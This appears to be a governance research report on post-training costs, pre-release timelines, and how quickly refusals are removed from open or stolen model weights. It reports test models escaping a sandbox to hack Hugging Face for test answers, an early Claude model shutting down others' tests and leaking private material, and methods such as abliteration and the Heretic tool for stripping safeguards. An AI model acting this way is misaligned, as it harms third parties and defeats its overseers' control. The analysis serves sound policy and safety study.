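*Olmo 3* (2025) gives a more realistic calendar time because it includes trial runs. Post-training its 32-billion-weight model took about nine days. The developers repeated each stage with different settings. For instruction tuning, they tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. At their assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the whole project cost $2.75 million, equivalent to 56 days on 1,024 chips. Post-training took roughly a sixth of that time.

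### Costs in 2026

*EngGPT2* (2026) is the closest match in 2026 to DeepSeek's disclosure, though its model is much smaller. It reports about 235,000 chip-hours for pretraining, 12,000 for an intermediate stage and 4,000 (1.7% of the pretraining figure) for post-training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model built from existing weights, for which post-training took a far larger share. That project used about 35,000 chip-hours for continued pretraining, 17,000 for instruction tuning and only 763 for reinforcement learning. Neither project tried to match the strongest models, so their small reinforcement-learning budgets are weak evidence of how much compute a leading developer would use.

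Reinforcement learning can cost much more for stronger models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that it cost $2.6 million for the larger of two models, about nine times what DeepSeek reports for R1 and half the cost of V3's pretraining. The run used thousands of chips. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, $2.6 million would buy 1.3 million chip-hours, or 26 days on a cluster the size of V3's. The model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose steadily with spending, from 58.4 to 72.6.

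### How much ability post-training adds

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 ways of improving a trained model by estimating how much extra training computation would have had the same effect. If a model trained with computation C and then improved does as well as an unimproved model trained with 5C, the improvement's *compute-equivalent gain* is 5. Most of the improvements had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining.

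| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of pretraining | Inference cost, as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browsing the web to answer questions | More than 13 | About 0.01% | 1 |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions to a maths problem | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Scaffolding for a programming agent | More than 10 | None | About 80 |

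Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains are also narrow. Early instruction tuning improved instruction following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training computation would have, but it didn't improve results on many other language tests. Even a narrow tenfold gain matters for an agreement that limits training computation, because a model trained with a tenth of the permitted computation could then perform that task as well as an unimproved model trained at the limit.

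Measurements from 2026 come from much stronger models. Cursor made Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. The training raised the model's score from 36.0 to 61.3 on CursorBench, Cursor's own programming test, and from 47.3 to 61.7 on the public Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the score rose from 65.1 to 73.7 with Cursor's scaffolding software, but Moonshot had already reported 73.0 for the original model with its own scaffolding. Some apparent training gains may therefore come from the model adapting to particular scaffolding.

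*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of models to estimate how well post-trained models can score for a given amount of pretraining. It defined this ceiling as the score that 98% of models with that much pretraining do not exceed. Models fresh from pretraining were already close to the ceiling on tests of knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions.

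The ceiling for mathematics also rose from each period to the next at the same amount of pretraining, while the ceilings for four of the six tests hardly changed. A limit on pretraining would therefore restrict a model's knowledge fairly reliably, but its reasoning much less so.

### Does post-training draw out ability or create it?

On one view, post-training mostly draws out what pretraining put into the weights. Interconnects compares it to Formula 1, where teams start the season with a new chassis and engine and then make the car much faster by working on everything else. Its author's team raised a small model's average score from 35 to 48 between two versions while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged. The essay's best evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand practice problems can improve a model's mathematics more than training on millions of worked examples. So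 little data seems unlikely to teach the subject from nothing. DeepSeek likewise credits the potential of its pretrained weights, which had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code.

The rival view is that post-training teaches new skills. One way to test this is to give a model many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts before training and 60 times afterwards, training has made it more reliable on a problem it could already sometimes solve. If training only ever did this, the average score would rise while the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts stayed flat. Cursor measured both for Composer 2, and both rose. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, also holds that reinforcement learning enables a model to do some tasks it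 could not do before with any amount of inference compute. However, it calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin.

Both views are probably right about part of the effect. Knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, and post-training seems to build new skills out of it, at least where practice is long and marking is reliable. If post-training could only draw out existing ability, an agreement that limits pretraining would also cap what anyone could get out of a model later. But the more post-training can add, the further a state can get with the weights the agreement allows it to have.

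### Why the end of training is becoming blurred

For years, developers improved their models mainly by doing more pretraining. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) describes a million-fold increase in pretraining between OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-4, followed by a shift to large amounts of reinforcement learning on pretrained models. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reported that major gains were now coming from this reinforcement learning. By then, Scale AI, which supplies training data to large developers, was working mostly on reinforcement learning, according to *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026). But pretraining is still growing. Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing.

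Further training can also keep improving old weights. Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 and Composer 2.5 in May, both built on Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone could download. Composer 2.5 was trained on 25 times as many automatically generated tasks as Composer 2, and Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the total computing used to build it, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it scored 63 on an independent index of coding agents, compared with 67 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Further training had brought publicly available weights close to the leading models of that spring, at least in programming.

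Some models keep training after release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes how Cursor turns customers' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the result and releases it, as often as every five hours. The measured gains were small; customers kept 2.28% more of the model's edits, for example. But a model trained this way has no finished version, so an inspector could not measure the time from the end of training to a dangerous capability.

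These changes have opposite effects on U. U starts when pretraining ends, so longer reinforcement learning increases it. If a new model needs a month of reinforcement learning before it is dangerous, other states have a month that they would not have had with R1.

A state can recover some of that time by using more chips, or by training several specialist models in parallel and merging them into one, as DeepSeek did for V4. It can debug its training software on a smaller version of a model, which took 64 chips instead of 512 in the experiments with DeepSeek-V3.2. It can also train an older, permitted model with reinforcement learning for months during the secret pretraining run, then train the new weights on that model's answers. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on answers from an R1-series model. The transfer was quick but far from complete, as V3 scored 39.2% on AIME and R1 scored 79.8%.

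If a state makes a permitted model dangerous through post-training alone, there is no prohibited pretraining run to detect, and the weights may have existed for years. In that case U may not give a useful warning, and other states would have to detect the post-training itself.

Reinforcement learning is harder to see than pretraining. Much of it is running the model to produce answers, which may look like ordinary commercial use. In the larger MiMo run, producing answers took 43.8% of the computing, grading them took 12.7%, and updating the weights took 43.5%. The work can also be split between distant clusters. Cursor generated Composer 2's practice answers on clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. After each step, it sent those clusters only the changes to the weights, a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion weights, through ordinary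 cloud storage. An inspector looking for one large, tightly connected cluster could miss more than half of such a run.

Limits set in FLOP also count less of the work done in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that pretraining uses 15–35% of a chip's theoretical speed and reinforcement learning only 5–20%. The same chips running for a month would therefore usually perform fewer operations in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, even if reinforcement learning improved the model more. Counting chips and the hours they run would avoid this problem, and the largest runs still need thousands of chips.

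## How long do developers wait before using a new model, and how much of the wait is optional?

In 2025 and 2026, leading AI companies typically released a new model within about six weeks of the first dated sign that it existed, and their own staff could use some models well before release. Much of the work in between protects the public from misuse or turns the model into a product. A state that wanted the model for itself could skip most of this work.

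### Dated cases

Developers rarely publish the date on which pretraining ended. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the dates on which outside testers got access to new models. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. Each access date shows that a working version of the model existed by then. The table combines some of these dates with others from the developers and the press. Developers or their testers disclosed every date in the table that is not marked as inferred.

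| Model | Pretraining over | First dated use or test | Release | Known gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | By August 2022 (inferred) | August 2022: OpenAI starts recruiting outside testers | March 2023, public | About 7 months |
| GPT-5 | Unknown | 10 July 2025: outside testers get a copy | 7 August 2025, public | 28 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Unknown | 13 November 2025: outside tests begin | 24 November 2025, public | 11 days |
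| Claude Opus 4.6 | Unknown | 24 January 2026: outside testers get a copy | 5 February 2026, public | 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unknown | 24 February 2026: staff start using it | 7 April 2026, selected partners | 42 days |
| GPT-5.5 | By 24 March 2026 (inferred) | 2 April 2026: outside tests begin | 23 April 2026, paying users | At least 30 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | About July 2026 (inferred) | Early August 2026: internal hacking tests | 3 September 2026, selected organisations | 1–2 months |

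Where the date pretraining ended is unknown, the real gap is probably longer than the one in the table, because post-training takes time and outside testers usually get access near the end of it. The versions they test may also differ from the one the company releases.

The clearest dates for internal use come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic held back from general release because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on 24 February, after 24 hours of checks. Earlier models had no such delay, and staff could start using them as soon as Anthropic judged a snapshot ready from tests run during training. Anthropic then changed Mythos Preview's training several times because of what the early versions did, so its staff were using the model before it was finished.

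The starting date for GPT-5.5 comes from a leaked memo. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* reported in late March 2026 that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model code-named Spud and expected to have a strong model in "a few weeks". Spud was probably GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to subscribers on 23 April, as Goldman reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (2026). The memo gives only the latest date pretraining could have ended, and it may have ended some weeks earlier. Outside testers were already measuring the model's knowledge of dangerous biology nine days after The Decoder's report.

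The evidence on GPT-6 Astra is less direct. *GPT 6*, a page of estimates by an outsider, puts the end of pretraining at about July 2026. The page is not very reliable, since it also dates OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning to the second half of August, whereas OpenAI places the pause soon after an incident in July. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, is better evidence. It reports that OpenAI collected web pages for the model until about May and some other data as late as 6 August. OpenAI was therefore probably still training Astra in August, which would make the finished version at most about four weeks old on 3 September. A limited set of organisations got access that day, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*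 (2026).

These four weeks included an unusual delay. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had held Astra back for "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the July incident and partly to make the launch safer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer delaying a model specifically because of its hacking ability. Competition usually pushes developers to release sooner. GPT-5.5 came out six weeks after GPT-5.4, which Goldman took as a sign of fierce competition.

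### What fills the wait

Unlike a state that keeps its model to itself, a company that sells access has to worry about what millions of strangers will do with the model. The table sorts the work by whether it is needed only when outsiders will use the model.

| Work before release | Time it took in known cases | Would a state need it for its own use? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on the task | Days to weeks | Yes |
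| Tests of dangerous abilities | A few days for first results | Yes, but only for the ability it wants |
| Checks that the model won't damage its owner's systems | 24 hours at Anthropic | Not strictly, but skipping them is risky |
| Safety training and filters against misuse | Up to about two months | No |
| Testing by outsiders | 3 working days to 4 weeks | No |
| Product engineering | Not disclosed | No, apart from scaffolding |
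| Waiting for chips | Not disclosed | Perhaps, but it has no customers to serve |
| Choosing a moment to launch | Not disclosed | No |

The times in the table do not add up to the total wait, because developers do much of this work at the same time. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview throughout post-training.

Protection against misuse seems to account for the longest delays. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April. When it launched Claude Fable 5 nine weeks later, on 9 June, it recalled saying at the time of the earlier release that it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. Fable 5 was a newer model, so the nine weeks do not measure the work on safeguards exactly. Fable 5's main addition was a set of filters that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases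 Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), such requests go to a weaker model.

Anthropic released the same weights to vetted partners without these extra filters, under the name Claude Mythos 5, and describes the two releases as configurations of one model. The weights could therefore do the restricted work all along, and the filters only limited who could use them for it. A state that trained such a model would have the unfiltered version from the start.

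Safety training changes the weights, but a developer doesn't have to undo it to get an unrestricted model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview mentions a "helpful only" version without any safeguards, which existed during training and was used for some of the company's risk tests. A state could stop training at a version like that.

OpenAI put a lot of effort into Astra's refusals. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes work on eating disorders, romantic role-play and gore for users under 18. This work matters for a public product, but it doesn't make the model better at hacking.

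Outside testing is optional even for companies, since it depends on developers volunteering access, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. By miclchen's count, GPT-5 had the longest recent testing window. METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, got access four weeks before release. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had so little time with Opus 4.6 that it declined to give a formal assessment. A state that wanted to keep a training run secret would presumably skip outside testing.

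A shortage of chips can also delay a release. OpenAI decided to close its video app Sora partly to free computing capacity for Spud, according to The Decoder. A company needs enough chips to serve its customers as well as for training, while a state can use its whole training cluster for the new model once pretraining ends.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

A model can do harm before anyone releases it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including a research model it never intended to release. Several models, mainly the research model, got out of their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to their test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Nobody had told them to attack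 another company. They obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's chief executive called the episode "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI (2026) ran the models with weakened refusals and without the filters it applies to its products, to measure the models' full ability. A state that wanted a hacking tool would choose much the same settings.

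OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models, including this one, during May and June. The models broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, between 11 days and ten weeks after that training began. OpenAI hasn't said when pretraining ended, so this case doesn't give a figure for U. It does show that release dates can be useless for estimating U, because this model had none.

The incident is weaker evidence about the most serious attacks. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and the target was an AI company's servers rather than critical infrastructure such as a power grid. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, so the unreleased model did not act alone. But the models found previously unknown flaws and used them against a real company without human guidance. A state's hackers would presumably do better if they chose the target and helped when the model got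 stuck.

Identifying the source of the attack also took several days. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and voluntarily disclosed the connection on 21 July. If the model had belonged to a secret government programme, Hugging Face might have known that an AI agent had attacked it without learning whose agent it was.

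### Why a state might still wait

A state can't plan an operation around a model until it knows what the model can do, and the model's abilities aren't obvious from its weights. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after a few days of tests, it could not rule out that Astra was at the "Critical" level. Under OpenAI's rules, this roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, more than three weeks later.

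OpenAI needed some of the extra weeks to find out what Astra could do. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an existing test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and asked experts to try the model against a hardened browser and operating system. A state whose old tests were no longer informative would need to do something similar before relying on the model in a war.

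A state might not need to test a model broadly before using it. Trying to break into a replica of the target tests exactly the ability the state wants, and if the attempt succeeds, the state also has a plan of attack. It doesn't have to measure how the model handles chemistry questions or whether it is polite. But a failed attack on a real target could alert the victim and reveal the model.

An unreliable model may also harm its owner. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents when staff used Claude Mythos Preview, nearly all of them with early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one test, it shut down similar tests that other people were running. Another time, it published internal technical material that its user wanted to keep private. The 24-hour check missed the worst of this behaviour, partly because the behaviour appeared mainly in long working sessions,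 which are hard to simulate.

Leaks like this would be especially awkward for a state hiding a training run, because a single public file could reveal what other states had been trying to find out, perhaps while they still had time to respond. Anthropic's experience is not exceptional. Axios' report on the Astra delay says the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions while testing Anthropic and OpenAI models, including attempts to create fake online identities. A state can skip the training that makes a model refuse harmful orders, but it still has good reason to want a model that does only what it is told.

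Accidents can cause longer delays than checks. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It did not restart its largest run until 28 August, nearly six weeks after noticing the problem. A state that skipped a week of checks and then had a similar accident would probably lose time overall.

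These are good reasons for some caution, but they do not justify anything like the seven months that OpenAI took to release GPT-4. Some precautions are quick, at least for a developer that has prepared them. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, running its models with the standing instructions and software used in ChatGPT reduced their tendency to attack surrounding systems, in some cases by more than a factor of 100, without any retraining. Monitoring a model's reasoning and actions adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for inference, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A state could write the instructions and build the monitors during pretraining.

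Anthropic's choices also suggest that developers will accept a lot of risk to use a more capable model. Despite the incidents, it judged the risks manageable and found early internal use "very valuable". A government that thought it was in a race, or feared that inspectors were closing in, would probably accept more.

### The shortest plausible interval

For a use that takes place entirely on computers, such as a cyberattack, the shortest plausible time from the end of pretraining to first use is about one to five weeks. This is an estimate from partial evidence, because none of the 2026 models in the table has public dates for both the end of pretraining and first use.

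The low end assumes eight days of reinforcement learning, which is what DeepSeek needed for R1-Zero on 512 chips, and a one-day check like Anthropic's. A state with several thousand chips could probably cut that nine-day total to a week. The high end assumes a run as large as the one for MiMo-V2.6, which would take about 26 days on 2,048 chips, followed by a week of testing. As a rough check on the range, OpenAI apparently got GPT-5.5 from the end of pretraining to paying customers in a month or somewhat more, including outside tests and safety work that a state could leave out.

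The range depends on several assumptions:

- The state has prepared its practice tasks, marking software and scaffolding in advance, and can use the training cluster as soon as pretraining ends.
- Reinforcement learning works without a serious failure. An accident like OpenAI's could add two to six weeks.
- The state will accept a tool that sometimes fails or misbehaves, and uses it under the supervision of skilled people.
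- A few weeks of reinforcement learning are enough to make the new model more dangerous than the models the state already has. If the strongest models now need several months of it, even five weeks is too short.
- The state waits for pretraining to end before it starts post-training.

The last assumption is the easiest to break. A state with spare chips could begin reinforcement learning on a copy of the weights saved several weeks before pretraining ends. The resulting model would be slightly weaker than the final one, but it could be ready the day pretraining finishes, which would reduce U to zero.

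## How quickly can safety training be removed from open or stolen weights?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove most of its refusals, often within minutes or hours, while keeping nearly all of its abilities. A state that trains its own model never has to add refusals, so removing them matters to someone who starts from another developer's finished model, either by downloading an open-weight model or by stealing a closed one. A thief would face only the refusals in the weights, because filters like those on Claude Fable 5 are separate software.

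### Why refusals are a thin layer

Safety training leaves a model's knowledge in place and mainly trains the model to withhold it in some situations. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research by Jain and colleagues that describes fine-tuning in general as putting a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities. The abilities seem to have changed, but a little further training brings them back.

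Each layer of a language model represents text as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Some directions in that space correspond to recognisable features of the text. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that one direction controlled refusal in the chat models tested. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but they largely lost the ability to refuse when the researchers erased this direction. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests too. Erasing a direction adds no knowledge of weapons or hacking, so whatever the models then explained must already have been in the weights.

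People who alter models now call this kind of edit *abliteration*. It can be incomplete. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model cannot do the task, and found a different direction for each. The kinds share a common core, but some refusal behaviour survives when a researcher erases a single direction. An altered model may therefore still refuse occasionally, which is a small obstacle if the user can rephrase the request and try again.

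### Time, cost and loss of ability

Meta invested heavily in safety training for its Llama 2 chat models. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid it using a single chip in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023). Volkov did the same to Meta's next generation of models in *Badllama 3* (2024), and estimated that the chip time needed had fallen from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

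Later cases involve stronger models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, removed the refusals from gpt-oss, an open-weight model made by their employer, OpenAI. According to an alert from the law firm Akerman, the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice reported in May 2026 on Heretic, a free tool that automates the process. The strongest model in the table below is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai abroad). Anthropic tested it in September 2026. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the cost of removing its safeguards, and *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives the result.

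| Source | Model | Time | Cost | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion weights | Not stated | Under $200 | Refused about 1% of harmful requests |
| Volkov | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 5 minutes | Under $0.50 | Refused far less often |
| Volkov | Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 45 minutes | Under $2.50 | Refused far less often |
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss, 120 billion weights | Not stated | Not stated | Refused almost nothing |
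| Akerman | Models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and others | Under 10 minutes on a laptop | Free tool | Answered requests about biological weapons and malware |
| Vonk; Stokel-Walker | GLM-5.3 | Not stated | About $1,200 | Complied with every harmful request in one set of tests |

GLM-5.3 probably cost more because it is much larger. It needs at least 217 GB of memory, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). But $1,200 is still trivial for a state and most criminal groups.

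The altered models lost little general ability. Lermen and colleagues' model did as well as before on two general tests, Volkov measured minimal losses on multiple-choice exams, and Wallace and colleagues kept gpt-oss's scores on difficult science questions. These tests are weaker evidence of how good the harmful answers are. Volkov points out that the usual success rate counts attempts to answer, so a model that replies with gibberish can score well. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point distinguishes a compliant answer from *uplift*, meaning how much the answer helps someone beyond what they could have found or done without the model, so a confident but wrong recipe is compliant but provides no uplift.

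There is less doubt that GLM-5.3's ability is real. In Anthropic's tests, it built complete attacks on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Anyone running the weights on their own machines can normally leave out the screening and monitoring.

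That leaves the training, which was often easy to bypass. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of attempts but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar view of open-weight models in general when it assessed GLM-5.3's predecessor. It concluded that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist cleverly worded requests.

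Only one person has to remove a model's safety training, because Volkov's methods produce an add-on file of under 100 MB that anyone with a copy of the same model can apply at once. A good altered version of the larger Llama 3 model appeared in public after 20 days. An altered version of GLM-5.3, which its maker advertised for "offensive cyber", was online by early October, within about five weeks of the weights' release. A state could start on the day it got the weights instead of waiting for volunteers. Safety training would probably delay it by a few days at most, which is too short to serve as warning time if other states need weeks to respond.

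### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Removing refusals gives access to the abilities a model already has, but an attacker might also train the model further to make it more dangerous. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much more dangerous such training could make it. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who could not train such a model from scratch but had skilled staff, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing. They then did the attacker's training themselves, using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software.

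For biology, they trained the model to search the web and to answer specialist questions, including questions about laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. The model improved substantially on many tests, mostly because it stopped refusing and could browse. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. It remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training on that task.

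To improve gpt-oss at hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 competition-style security puzzles. It improved slightly on professional-level puzzles, but by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, every model they tested scored zero unless it got hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so refusals had not been the obstacle. It mismanaged its time, misused its tools and dropped promising approaches too early. They also tried other kinds of training and scaffolding, but none added more than four percentage points.

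Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of professional-level puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws can fail that many times and keep trying, but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a live network probably cannot.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that it rated below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest, although the two did about equally well on tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation. It also did worse than o3 at hacking. Among open-weight models, it was generally the best at biology, often by a small margin. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded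 that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field. OpenAI then released the weights.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, so their comparison underestimates what an attacker could get out of those models. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, and it means the study doesn't measure how dangerous open-weight models already were. They also used simple scaffolding and fairly little training data, which included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

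The hacking result was probably right for gpt-oss, which had already gone through so much reinforcement learning that a little more made little difference. But the result doesn't establish a general limit. Cursor later raised an open-weight model's programming scores considerably with much longer training. GLM-5.3 could build working attacks without any such additional training, so a year after the gpt-oss study, an attacker could get a capable hacking tool just by removing a model's refusals.

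### Defences against tampering

Developers have tried two approaches. The first is to make safety training harder to undo. Researchers have built several methods, including *circuit breaking*, which trains a model so that harmful material scrambles its internal processing. The second is to remove dangerous material from the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. Wallace et al. and O'Brien et al. tested versions of the second approach and got different results.

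O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. In the strictest version, they discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training and did not measurably harm the models' other abilities. The team tested the models on harmless questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons, then tried to teach the models the missing material.

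| Defence | Fine-tuning it withstood | What defeated it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tamper-resistant post-training, including circuit breaking | From a few dozen to several hundred steps | Further fine-tuning; for circuit breaking, even fine-tuning on harmless text |
| Filtered pretraining data | 10,000 steps, the most tested | Giving the model a passage that contained the answer |
| Filtering and circuit breaking together | About the same as filtering alone | Fine-tuning combined with such a passage |

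Harmless fine-tuning can weaken circuit breaking, so a company could remove the protection by accident while adapting a model to its own documents. Another method, TAR, trains a model against simulated tampering. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their experiments because earlier studies had found that it held up poorly against fine-tuning, made the model less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

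Filtering did much better, but the 10,000-step attack was small. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost under $150 even at $4 per chip-hour. A state could spend thousands of times as much and collect the missing scientific papers itself. The experiment therefore shows that filtering stops a cheap attack that would defeat other defences, but not how long filtering would delay a government laboratory. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out more of the missing material from the data that remained.

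Partial filtering may do very little. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut. The contrast with O'Brien and colleagues' result suggests that a filter has to remove nearly all of the relevant text to have much effect.

An attacker can also give a filtered model the missing facts through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right passages could read them without the model. That is a fair point about simple facts, but a model might still help by combining many passages into a plan. They also suggest that a company could make use of this weakness by keeping sensitive material in a separate database and opening it only to trusted customers. Someone who stole the weights would then get a model without that material,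 unless they also stole the database.

Filtering training data is less promising against hacking, because repairing software and attacking it take much the same knowledge. A developer could hardly remove that knowledge without making the model worse at programming, which many customers pay for.

Progress since 2025 in making safeguards harder to remove has been modest, at least in the models people use. In May 2026, Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* still described the evidence for filtering training data as early research. Z.ai spent two weeks strengthening GLM-5.3's safeguards, but Anthropic removed them a month later. Filtering could slow down a group that steals or downloads someone else's model for use in biology, but it offers no protection against a state that does its own pretraining, because that state chooses the data.

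### How common altered models are

Most people who want an unrestricted model can download one that someone else has already altered. Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026, according to Stokel-Walker. NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, counted over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Puresource News. The creator of Heretic, a tool for altering models, says that people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total, according to Akerman. WYSU (2026), a public radio station in Ohio, reported that Heretic can alter a model in as little as a few minutes.

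These figures count uploads and downloads, not dangerous users. Several altered models may come from the same original, and many are too weak to help much with a serious attack. People also want them for harmless reasons, such as fiction or security work that an ordinary model refuses to discuss. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing the restrictions merely turns a model into "an answering machine". But criminals also use such models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes services, some running on uncensored models, that sell phishing emails and malicious code.

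Hugging Face forbids models designed for breaking into systems but has enforced this ban unevenly. In early October it took down the GLM-5.3 version advertised for "offensive cyber". In November the same creator was still offering another altered version of GLM-5.3 to anyone who accepted certain conditions, and claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Taking down a page also doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

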